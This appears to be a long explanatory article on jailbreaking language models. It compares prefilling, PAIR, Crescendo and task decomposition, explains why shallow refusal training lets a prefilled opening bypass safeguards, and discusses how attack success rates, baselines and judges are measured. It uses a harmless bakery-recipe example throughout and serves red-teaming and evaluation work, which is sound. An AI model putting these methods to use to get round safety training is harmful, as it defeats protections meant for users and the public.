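# Jailbreak techniques for chatbots and agents: prefilling, PAIR, Crescendo and task decomposition compared

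## What a jailbreak is and how the four techniques differ in outline

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a language model to produce something its safeguards are meant to prevent. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train their models to refuse some requests, including requests for help building weapons or breaking into computer networks. This training changes how a model responds to such requests but leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes jailbreaks as attempts to narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

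Four published techniques jailbreak a model in different ways. Prefilling writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, has a second model rewrite the request until a version works. Crescendo escalates its requests over a conversation, and task decomposition splits a request into parts that each look harmless. Security teams run the same procedures against their own systems, a practice called red teaming. Anyone who runs or judges such a test needs to distinguish the four, because they require different access to the target model (the model under test) and a defence against one may do nothing against another.

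*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, formally defines a jailbreak. The attacker starts with a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, transforms it and sends the result. The jailbreak succeeds if the answer fulfils the original request. A judge (a person, a rule or another model) compares the answer with the original request because the transformed prompt may look like a question about something else. This definition fits PAIR very well but fits prefilling badly, because prefilling alters the answer and can leave the request untouched. Xu and colleagues exclude prefilling from their study as an external manipulation. Task decomposition may involve no single transformed prompt, which is why the broader definition needs the word "procedure".

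### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product. For an answer made up of tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on:

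P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

Every factor depends on all the text before it, including the part of the answer already written, so early tokens strongly affect what follows. An answer that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with a list of ingredients will probably continue the list. The formula has no term for who wrote the earlier tokens, so the calculation for t₁₁ is the same even if somebody else supplied t₁ to t₁₀.

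A chatbot uses the same mechanism, but its software formats the conversation as one long sequence, with markers that show whose turn it is. *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) shows the layout for Vicuna, an early open-weight chat model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run). The system part comes first and holds standing instructions from the application's operator. The user part follows and holds the person's message. A marker then opens the assistant's turn, and the model starts writing after it.

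OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, divides the roles more finely. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from companies that build on its models, and tool messages from programs such as a search function. Instructions from a higher role override those from a lower one, and assistant and tool messages carry no authority by default. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the roles.

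Someone who types into the ChatGPT website controls only the user messages. According to OpenAI, a developer who connects through the API, the interface for programs, can send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that the model never wrote. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that API users send the earlier messages back with each exchange so that the model has the full context. The caller therefore supplies the conversation history and can change it.

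Anthropic has begun to limit this. On several recent Claude models, the API returns an error if the caller has changed the messages before a stored block of the model's reasoning, unless the caller agrees to have that block dropped. Anthropic says the restriction is meant to prevent distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs), so it is not a jailbreak defence, but it can still interfere with a test that edits earlier turns.

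### How training teaches refusal

Before safety training, a model has only learned to continue text, and it will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers then usually train it in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers, a reward based on human preferences scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization (DPO) for the second stage, which trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The Indian Express puts the number of examples in the thousands. The model has to infer from them which other requests to refuse, and the newspaper describes the method as only partly effective.

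Safety training shifts the probabilities of the model's responses rather than adding a list of forbidden topics for the software to consult. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined where in the answer this shift occurs. They gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers placed a short refusal at the start of its answers, that share fell to 2.1%, so a few opening words reduced harmful answers nearly as much as safety training would.

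Qi and colleagues also compared the trained and untrained models token by token using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The models differed strongly over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less after that. The researchers attribute this to how models are trained. People who write example answers do not write ones that start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for what it would write after one.

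These were small models from 2023 and 2024. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppresses unsafe text further into the answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, its average suppression across three models was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for ordinary DPO. Shallow refusal seems to result from particular training methods, which developers can change.

### Safeguards around the model, and prompt injection

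Refusal is one safeguard among several, and an Anthropic spokesperson told The Indian Express that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." Xu and colleagues sort defences by whether they act on the input before it reaches the model, the system prompt, the model's parameters (through fine-tuning), the generation process or the finished output. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it flags. Companies also monitor usage and ban accounts.

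The manual tests by Russinovich and colleagues show why a tester has to separate these layers. On two of ten tasks, Google's Gemini chatbot produced the forbidden content and an output filter then blocked it. The researchers checked this by running the underlying model through the API without the filter. The jailbreak had therefore worked on the model but not on the full product, and a report that gives only one of these results would mislead. With an open-weight model, the outer layers exist only if the person running it adds them, and that person can also remove the refusal training.

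Jailbreaking is also different from prompt injection, though people often confuse the terms. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get forbidden output. In a prompt injection, as the term is used here, a third party plants instructions in a web page, an email or other material that the model reads, and the model follows them. The user has typically done nothing wrong. OpenAI's document separates the two risks in much the same way, with malicious instructions hidden in a website under one heading and harmful requests from users or developers under another.

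The distinction owes a lot to Willison (2024), a software developer who complained in a blog post that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He draws it slightly differently. In his wording, preserved in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted input, whereas jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model. On that definition, the untrusted input can come from the user. Others use the terms even more loosely. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* notes that the 2025 risk list from OWASP, a body that publishes security guidance, groups the two together. Readers of test reports should therefore check which meaning the testers intended.

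### The four techniques on one harmless example

Suppose a bakery runs a chatbot. Its developer has trained the model to help with any question about baking, except that it must refuse to give the recipe for the bakery's anniversary cake. The recipe was in the training data, so the model can produce it, but it declines when a user asks directly.

With prefilling, the tester asks for the recipe openly but also writes the first words of the assistant's answer, so that it begins as a recipe would. The model continues from there, after the point where a refusal would usually appear.

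PAIR uses a second language model, the attacker model, to write the prompts. The attacker model sends the chatbot a disguised request for the recipe, and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives its prompt, the reply and the score, and writes a new version. The chatbot gets each version with no record of the earlier ones.

A Crescendo attack starts with a harmless topic, perhaps the history of celebration cakes. Each later message goes slightly further and builds on what the chatbot has just written, until the conversation reaches the recipe. If the chatbot refuses a step, the tester removes that turn and tries another, which Russinovich and colleagues call backtracking.

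In task decomposition, the tester splits the request for the anniversary cake recipe into separate requests for a sponge, a filling and an icing. The chatbot receives each subtask without the others and has no reason to refuse it. The tester then assembles the pieces, or has a weaker model without the restriction do it. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, say that this misuses a model "without jailbreaking" it, since no safety mechanism has failed. That is fair if "jailbreaking" refers only to a model's own outputs, but the distinction makes little difference to the bakery, since its recipe has still been revealed.

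The four techniques appeared within about eight months of each other. Chao and colleagues submitted PAIR in October 2023, and Vega and colleagues published an early form of prefilling that December under the name "priming attacks". Crescendo followed in April 2024, and Jones and colleagues' paper on task decomposition, which used combinations of safe models, came out in June. They credit the idea behind decomposition to Glukhov and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that no refusal mechanism can guarantee safety when harmless subtasks add up to a harmful whole. The original experiments ran on models such as Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are several generations older than those now in use.

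### What the attacker has to control

Researchers usually divide an attacker's access to a model into two levels. Black-box access lets the attacker only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also lets them use the model's parameters and internal calculations. PAIR, Crescendo and task decomposition all work with black-box access. Prefilling fits neither level exactly, because the attacker doesn't need to know the parameters but must control how the answer begins, which an ordinary chat window does not allow.

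Vega and colleagues point out that anyone running an open-weight model has this control automatically, and that an application can remove it by confining the user's text to the user part of the input. Some providers once offered it on purpose. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to control the format of an answer or keep a character consistent in role-play. At least some newer Claude models reject it. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a forum user, cormierjohn, reported an error from Claude Opus 4.7 on Databricks stating that the conversation must end with a user message.

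PAIR depends on being able to retry. Chao and colleagues ran 30 parallel streams of up to three rounds each, for a maximum of 90 queries per request, and also needed an attacker model and a judge. Surveys classify PAIR differently. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) lists it among multi-turn attacks because it makes repeated attempts. From the target model's side, however, PAIR is single-turn, because every attempt is a single message in a fresh conversation.

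Crescendo is fully multi-turn and relies on the conversation history, so an ordinary user has enough access to carry it out. Russinovich and colleagues used the edit button in ChatGPT and Gemini to replace refused messages, and restarted the conversation in chat services without one. Crescendo cannot build on earlier replies if a chatbot keeps no history between messages.

Task decomposition requires several requests and a way to combine the answers. In the set-up that Jones and colleagues define, the attacker chooses a model and a prompt at each step, can draw on all earlier outputs, and may use a different model each time. Each provider may therefore receive only a harmless-looking part of the task.

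## Setting up a test and deciding whether an attempt succeeded

Testers usually report jailbreak results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which an attack succeeds, as scored by a stated judge and within a stated limit on attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name misleading because the rate normally counts requests, not attacks. If an attacker sends 90 prompts for one request and only the last prompt works, the request still counts as a full success.

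Some testers count individual answers instead of requests. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, divide the number of rule-breaking answers by the total number of answers given under attack. The two methods can give very different figures. If a tester makes eleven attempts at each of ten requests, and one attempt per request succeeds, the attack success rate is 100% by request and 9% by answer.

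An attack success rate (ASR) means little unless the reader knows which requests the testers used, how the model answered them without an attack, how many tries the attack had, who or what judged the answers, and how harmful an answer had to be to count as a success.

### The request set

Many early experiments used AdvBench, a list of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues released in 2023. It contains duplicates and near-duplicates, so one weak spot in a model can count several times. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a subset of 50 requests that earlier researchers had cleaned.

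Chao and colleagues ran their main PAIR experiments on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, spread evenly over ten categories such as physical harm and disinformation. HarmBench's test set has 400 requests, labelled by subject and type so testers can see where a model fails. StrongREJECT contains only requests whose answers require specific harmful information. Souly, Lu and Bowen built it because they found that earlier evaluations greatly overstated how well jailbreaks work (*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, 2024).

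A smaller set of requests gives a less precise success rate. If half the requests succeed, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 requests and 14 with 50. A five-point difference between two attacks tested on sets of this size could easily be due to chance.

A larger set doesn't help if its requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly forbidden requests that Chu and colleagues had written from the usage policies of major AI companies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Among ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly acceptable. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the whole set without any attack, and 80% or more in some categories. Chu and colleagues had presented high success rates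 on the political requests as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards, but success on mostly borderline or acceptable requests can't show that.

Maple and colleagues at MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes AI benchmarks, screened their requests to avoid this. They sent the consortium's public pool of about 12,000 prompts to 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two, as evidence that the request was hazardous. They then ranked the remaining prompts by how many models had answered safely, kept the top 75 in each of 11 hazard categories, and had two people choose 24 from each. Most models handle the resulting 264 requests safely when asked directly, so an attack has room to increase the number of unsafe answers. The requests are not a random sample of harmful requests, so the scores do not estimate how often a model fails in general.

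Published sets also become less useful over time because developers can train on them. JailbreakBench asks researchers to release their attack prompts so that others can reproduce the results. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts private and lets approved reviewers inspect them, which helps prevent developers from training on them but makes the test harder to check. A company testing its own product also needs private requests because public sets don't cover requests specific to that product, such as those about the bakery's anniversary cake.

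### The baseline and the attempt budget

Some requests succeed without an attack, so testers first send every request unchanged. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) defines the Resilience Gap as the share of safe answers without an attack minus the share under attack.

In the October 2026 results from Maple and colleagues, eight open-weight models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the unchanged requests and 18.65% of the attack prompts, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The unsafe share rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. Although the two categories have similar rates under attack, the attacks account for nearly all of the violent crime rate and none of the sexual content rate. Each category's baseline is a small sample of 192 answers (24 requests to each of eight models), so 1.56% is three answers.

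Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers with the attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognised the attack or failed to understand the altered prompt, or that the judge may have failed to decode the answers. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and only recognising the attack would mean that the models are robust.

The baseline must also have the same number of tries as the attack. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n tries is:

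P(success within n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50% after 35 tries and about 90% after 115, even though later tries are no more effective than the first. For tries with a 1% chance each, Nguyen and colleagues give a chance of about 60% after 90 tries, the maximum that Chao and colleagues allowed PAIR.

Published comparisons have often ignored the effect of repeated tries. Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request but gave the unchanged requests only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unchanged requests 50 tries on Llama 2 7B Chat, the success rate was 83%. In the original study, the best jailbreak reached 88% on that model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but most of the sophisticated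 methods' apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

This result depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so repeating a request should return the same answer. Chao and colleagues tested their target models at 0, whereas the 83% baseline used a very high 2.0. Nguyen and colleagues used 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. They sent Llama 2 each of 50 unchanged AdvBench requests 100 times. Every request succeeded at least once according to a judge that looks for refusal phrases, and half did according to a stricter judge. With a single try, none had succeeded under either judge.

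In a further experiment with 100 requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that temperature barely changed the success rate for a single try, which stayed near 20% except at the highest settings. However, raising the temperature considerably increased the success rate over 49 tries. Many requests that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success on each try, so repeated tries were likely to produce a success.

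For this reason, an average single-try ASR is not enough to calculate a many-try ASR. If one model has a 2% chance of failing on each of 100 requests, and another always fails on two of them and never on the rest, both have a single-try ASR of 2%. After 115 tries per request, the first model has an ASR of about 90%, while the second still has 2%.

Comparisons between attacks are also misleading when one attack is allowed more answers than another. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for a method that varies the model's sampling settings, against 31% for GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first method was allowed 392 answers per request and GCG only one. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that repeatedly rewriting the prompt beat DeepInception, a fictional-scenario attack, by 32 percentage points when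 rewriting was allowed up to 25 answers and DeepInception one. When each was allowed at most five, rewriting was 50 points behind. This change also reduced rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

Attacks can also take different amounts of effort to get the same number of answers. PAIR calls an attacker model and a judge at every step, and GCG needs heavy computation before it sends anything. Successive PAIR prompts are also not independent, because each draws on earlier failures. The formula therefore gives the success rate expected from independent repeated attempts, which an adaptive attack has to beat.

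### How judges differ

The simplest judge is a keyword rule that counts an answer as a jailbreak if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. Other judges are classifiers trained on labelled answers, or general language models given written instructions.

Nguyen and colleagues applied one judge of each kind to eight attacks on three small open-weight models. One attack, which translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, had an ASR of 96.0% under the keyword rule, 62.7% under a trained classifier and 2.7% under a language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers read the 50 answers from Vicuna that the classifier had selected and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, with no refusal phrase but no help either.

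Chao and colleagues compared six judges before choosing one for PAIR. They collected 100 prompt-response pairs, about half of them jailbreaks, and asked three expert annotators to label them. The annotators agreed 95% of the time, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. In the table below, a false positive is a failed attempt that the judge counts as a success, and a false negative is a jailbreak that it misses. The last two columns show the ASR each judge would report if the attack's true success rate were 10% or 50%.

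| Judge | Agreement with annotators | False positives | False negatives | Reported ASR if truth is 10% | Reported ASR if truth is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% | 24% | 55% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% | 11% | 28% |
| Keyword rule | 80% | 23% | 16% | 29% | 54% |
| BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% | 6% | 15% |
| Trojan Detection Challenge classifier | 81% | 11% | 30% | 17% | 41% |
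| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% | 12% | 30% |

The calculation uses a formula that Chouldechova and colleagues also give:

reported ASR = true ASR × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true ASR) × false positive rate

If 100 of 1,000 jailbreak attempts truly succeed, GPT-4 finds 93 of them and wrongly flags 144 of the 900 failures, so it reports 237 successes, or about 24%. Llama Guard finds only 53 and wrongly flags 63, so it reports 116, or about 12%. Llama Guard comes closer to the true rate of 10% because the 47 successes it misses nearly offset the 63 failures it wrongly flags, but more than half of the successes it reports are false.

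If the true rate is 50%, GPT-4's estimate is only about five points too high, while Llama Guard's is 20 points too low. Which judge is more accurate therefore depends on how often the attack works, which the test is meant to measure. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount jailbreaks, and because anyone can download it and repeat the experiment. They estimated the judges' error rates from only about 50 jailbreaks and 50 failed attempts, so some of the rates could be off by ten points or more.

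The choice of judge model can change the ASR even when the instructions stay the same. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) asked three small models (8 to 12 billion parameters) whether each answer complied with the request. For an improved version of GCG, the ASR was 6% with one judge and 88% with another. For PAIR, it ranged from 8% to 84%. Each judge model also guided the attack while it ran, so these gaps reflect differences in the attacks as well as in the final verdicts. Larger models may agree more closely.

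Davis and colleagues propose a different procedure, in which a model sees only the answer and reconstructs the request it would satisfy. The model then compares this reconstruction and several decoy requests with the original. If the reconstruction matches the original better than the decoys do in most comparisons, the attempt counts as a jailbreak. This procedure cut the spread for the improved GCG from 82 points to 12 and almost never counted a refusal as a success. It also missed many real jailbreaks whose answers did not reveal enough about the request, so Davis and colleagues advise against using it alone to certify a model as safe.

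### When a judge's error rates can be trusted

A judge that works well on one set of answers may do badly on another. In Chao and colleagues' comparison, Llama Guard produced fewer false positives than GPT-4. But *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, reports that Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe and that a GPT judge had a much lower false positive rate. The studies used different conversations and probably different versions of the judges.

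The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four specialised judges with human labels on more than 6,000 answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. However, people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which judges usually get right. The result describes accuracy on difficult answers rather than on all answers, though the difficult ones have a large effect on an ASR.

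When checked against human labels, Maple and colleagues' panel of judge models passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as harmful. These error rates cannot apply to the whole benchmark, because a judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would give even a perfectly safe model an ASR of 37.9%, and the overall ASRs were 11.08% and 18.65%. The labelled answers were presumably harder to judge than the rest. MLCommons itself recommends checking judges separately for each family of attacks, because an overall figure can hide types of attack that the judges assess poorly.

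A judge's error rate also depends on which answers it is a share of. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7% for its judge, which are 26 and 10 errors out of all 270 checked answers. The paper's other figures imply that about 195 of those answers were harmful and 75 were harmless. The false negative rate is usually the share of harmful answers the judge missed, and the false positive rate the share of harmless answers it wrongly flagged. By those definitions, both rates are about 13%.

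Judge errors matter more when an attack gets many attempts. Suppose a model never complies and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. If the errors are independent, 90 tries will produce at least one false success for about 60% of requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge errors accounted for much of the apparent success of Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request and keeps the answer a judge rates most likely to be harmful. False positives can also accumulate in PAIR, although the paper treats it as free of this problem. The published version of PAIR sends the judge's scores back to the attacker model and stops at the first success.

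If testers know the error rates for the answers they are judging, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

true ASR = (reported ASR − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

GPT-4's 23.7% then becomes 10% again. Putting MLCommons' overall figures into the formula gives a negative success rate, which confirms that the error rates came from an unrepresentative set of answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a more flexible method that builds the error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between groups of answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes a simpler correction by multiplying the ASR by the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. This removes false positives but doesn't account for jailbreaks the judge missed.

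Each of these corrections requires people to label a sample of answers from the test itself, covering each attack and each target model. The sample must include answers that the judge marked as safe, because they are needed to estimate how many jailbreaks the judge missed.

### How harmful or useful an answer must be

Judges often give a score, and testers decide which scores count as a success. According to *TRAP* (2026), the judges originally published with PAIR and a related attack called TAP count only the highest rating as a success, whereas *TRAP*'s own main judge accepts 7 or higher out of 10. An answer rated 8 would therefore succeed only under *TRAP*'s rule. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a five-point scale and counted level 3 and above as a success, which includes partial answers with heavy disclaimers.

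StrongREJECT scores how useful an answer appears to be. The judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. For any other answer, Nguyen and colleagues give the formula as:

score = (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

Suppose the bakery's chatbot lists the ingredients of the anniversary cake but gives no quantities. If the judge rates the answer 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, that answer scores 0.5. A complete, convincing recipe scores 1. Nguyen and colleagues count only scores above 0.5 as successes, so the list of ingredients would fail.

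An average score and an ASR can rank attacks differently. Suppose one attack always produces an answer that scores 0.5, while another produces a perfect answer half the time and a refusal the other half. Both average 0.5, but the first has an ASR of zero and the second has an ASR of 50%. The second is clearly worse for a tester worried about dangerous instructions, and the average alone would not show this.

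MLCommons scores an answer on two properties, each from 0 to 2. Legitimization is how far the answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and enablement is how much practical help it gives. In most categories, a score of 2 on either makes the answer a violation. This rule catches an answer that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it, as well as one that praises a crime without offering any help. StrongREJECT would probably give the second answer a low score. The two methods measure different things, so a tester should choose the one that fits the harm being tested.

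Reviewers also agree less on the separate scores than on the final verdict. When nine reviewers rated the same 40 answers, their reliability score was 0.88 for whether an answer was a violation, 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement. A single reviewer labelled the rest of the 859 answers.

Neither method shows whether the information is correct. A detailed, confident cake recipe can get full marks from StrongREJECT even if the cake is inedible. This matters in practice because Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that bypass a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable.

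Testing harmful instructions for accuracy is difficult and can be dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as biology and mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. Across eight jailbreaks and five sets of questions, jailbroken answers were consistently less useful, a loss they call the jailbreak tax. All the jailbreaks they tested got past the refusal to do mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. A high attack success rate (ASR) therefore doesn't show that an attacker got anything that works. The refusals were artificial, so the exact loss may differ for the harmful subjects that companies train their models to refuse.

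### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) do not support the conclusions drawn from them. The first of their two conditions for a valid comparison is that both rates measure the same kind of thing. Comparing a rate over 392 tries with a rate for one try fails this condition. They liken it to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for the new drug and three-year survival for the old one, which would be an unfair comparison no matter how many patients took part.

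The second condition is that the requests and the judge must measure what the testers claim to measure. Using the same judge throughout does not ensure this. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both truly fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge reports an ASR of 46% for one and 60% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on their answers. In practice, Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's unusual safe responses as jailbreaks, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

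MLCommons tries to reduce the effect of judge errors by grading each model relative to a fixed reference model scored by the same judge. Errors that affect all models equally should then largely cancel out. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may vary between models and attacks, in which case the grades remain biased.

Even a valid ASR doesn't measure everything a security team may care about. Xu and colleagues note that an attack with a high ASR can still work inconsistently when repeated. Two attacks with similar rates may also exploit different weaknesses and need different defences.

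None of this matters much if the aim is only to show that a weakness exists, because one harmful answer, checked by a person, is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such tests from their criticism. But a team needs comparable success rates to learn whether a new defence helped or which of two attacks is more dangerous.

The MLCommons benchmark is of limited use for these techniques because it tests single prompts from an attacker who controls only the user's message. This excludes prefilling, Crescendo and any decomposition that combines several answers, so testers of those techniques have to make and document the choices themselves. They should also save every prompt, answer and verdict so that a later reader can apply another judge or calculate the ASR for fewer attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs lacked the detail they needed.

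## Prefilling: writing the start of the model's answer

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define the technique with the same token probabilities that govern ordinary generation. The attacker fixes the first k tokens of the answer, written ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, and the model produces its own first token at position k + 1:

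yₖ₊₁ ~ P(next token | request, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

The symbol ~ means the software samples the token from that distribution. The attack skips the positions where a refusal would normally begin, without changing the model's parameters.

Suppose the bakery's chatbot opens with a refusal 97% of the time. In the other 3% of cases it opens by agreeing, and after an agreeing opening it turns back to a refusal only 5% of the time. The chance of getting the recipe is then:

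P(recipe) = P(agreeing opening) × P(no turning back | agreeing opening) = 0.03 × 0.95 ≈ 3%

A prefill sets the first factor to 1, so the chance rises to 95%. The 97% refusal rate that a tester sees with the plain request no longer affects the result. Two chatbots that refuse equally often in an ordinary test can therefore behave very differently under prefilling, depending on how often each one returns to refusing after a compliant opening.

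### Why a few words are enough

In the toy case, training has made agreeing openings rare but has barely changed what the model writes after one. Qi and colleagues call such safety training shallow, and they found the same pattern when they compared Llama-2-7B-Chat, token by token, with the model before safety training.

That comparison covers only the probabilities of output tokens, so it doesn't show whether a prefilled model has failed to recognise the request as harmful. Kwon (2026) examined this in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* using activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token it reads. Kwon trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate harmful from harmless prompts using the activations at the prompt's last token. On four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, the probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one at least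 99% of the time.

A short agreeing prefill then cut the refusal rate of one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 100% to 3%. The harmful prompts it now answered averaged a probe score of 0.975 out of 1, compared with 0.055 for harmless prompts. Part of this result was guaranteed, as Kwon acknowledges, because a language model processes text from left to right, so words added to the answer cannot alter the activations at the end of the prompt. The experiment does show that those activations carried a strong harm signal and that the model answered anyway.

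Kwon tested where refusal breaks down by adding the harm signal back into the activations at different points across the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding it over the first half of this stretch restored refusals on 42% of prompts, about the same as adding it over the whole stretch (41%). Adding it over the second half restored refusals on only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at a single token where the answer starts restored them on 9%. The critical part of the answer is therefore early but longer than one token.

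A larger change to the activations worked better. Kwon measured the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied, then added that difference to the first half of prefilled answers. This restored refusals on 74% of prompts not used in the measurement, while a random change of the same size restored no refusals.

Kwon also blocked the early part of the answer from attending to the prefill (attention is how a model draws on earlier tokens). Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, but were 1% when Kwon blocked a similar amount of attention to other tokens. In a version of the model without safety training, blocking attention to the prefill cut the share of answers with harmful content from 64% to 25%. That version had no trained refusal for the prefill to suppress, so the prefill seems to work mostly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text.

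The attack's success also depends on what the model agrees to in the opening. When Kwon kept the harmful request but supplied an opening in which the model agreed to do something harmless, none of the answers contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% under the usual attack.

These results come from one independent researcher, Kwon, who tested mostly very small models and detected refusals by looking for set phrases. In a separate check of the content, 94% of the answers without such phrases were coherent and harmful, so the phrase list probably didn't create the effect. The same kind of prefill was somewhat weaker on larger models, leaving refusal rates of 24% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 15% on a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model.

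### How often prefilling works

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, tested 23 types of prefill on 50 open-weight models. They used ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests that mostly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared five versions of each prefill type, which allowed the attack 115 answers per request. The baseline was also allowed 115 answers, all to the unchanged request.

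Two judge models scored every answer without seeing the prefill. One rated how much the answer would help with the harmful request, and a score of at least 4 out of 5 counted as harmful. The other gave a yes-or-no verdict. In the main results, an answer counts as a success only if both judges found it harmful.

The researchers report two attack success rates. The best-strategy rate is the share of requests that succeeded with the single most effective type of prefill, given five tries per request. The any-strategy rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 prefilled answers succeeded. For a fair comparison, they split the 115 baseline answers into 23 groups of five and report the best group's rate. The table gives both rates for several of the larger models.

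| Model | No prefill, best group of five | No prefill, all 115 tries | Best strategy | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 54% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 23% | 67% | 91% | 97% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 16% | 74% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8% | 9% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6% | 7% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1% | 1% | 32% | 75% |
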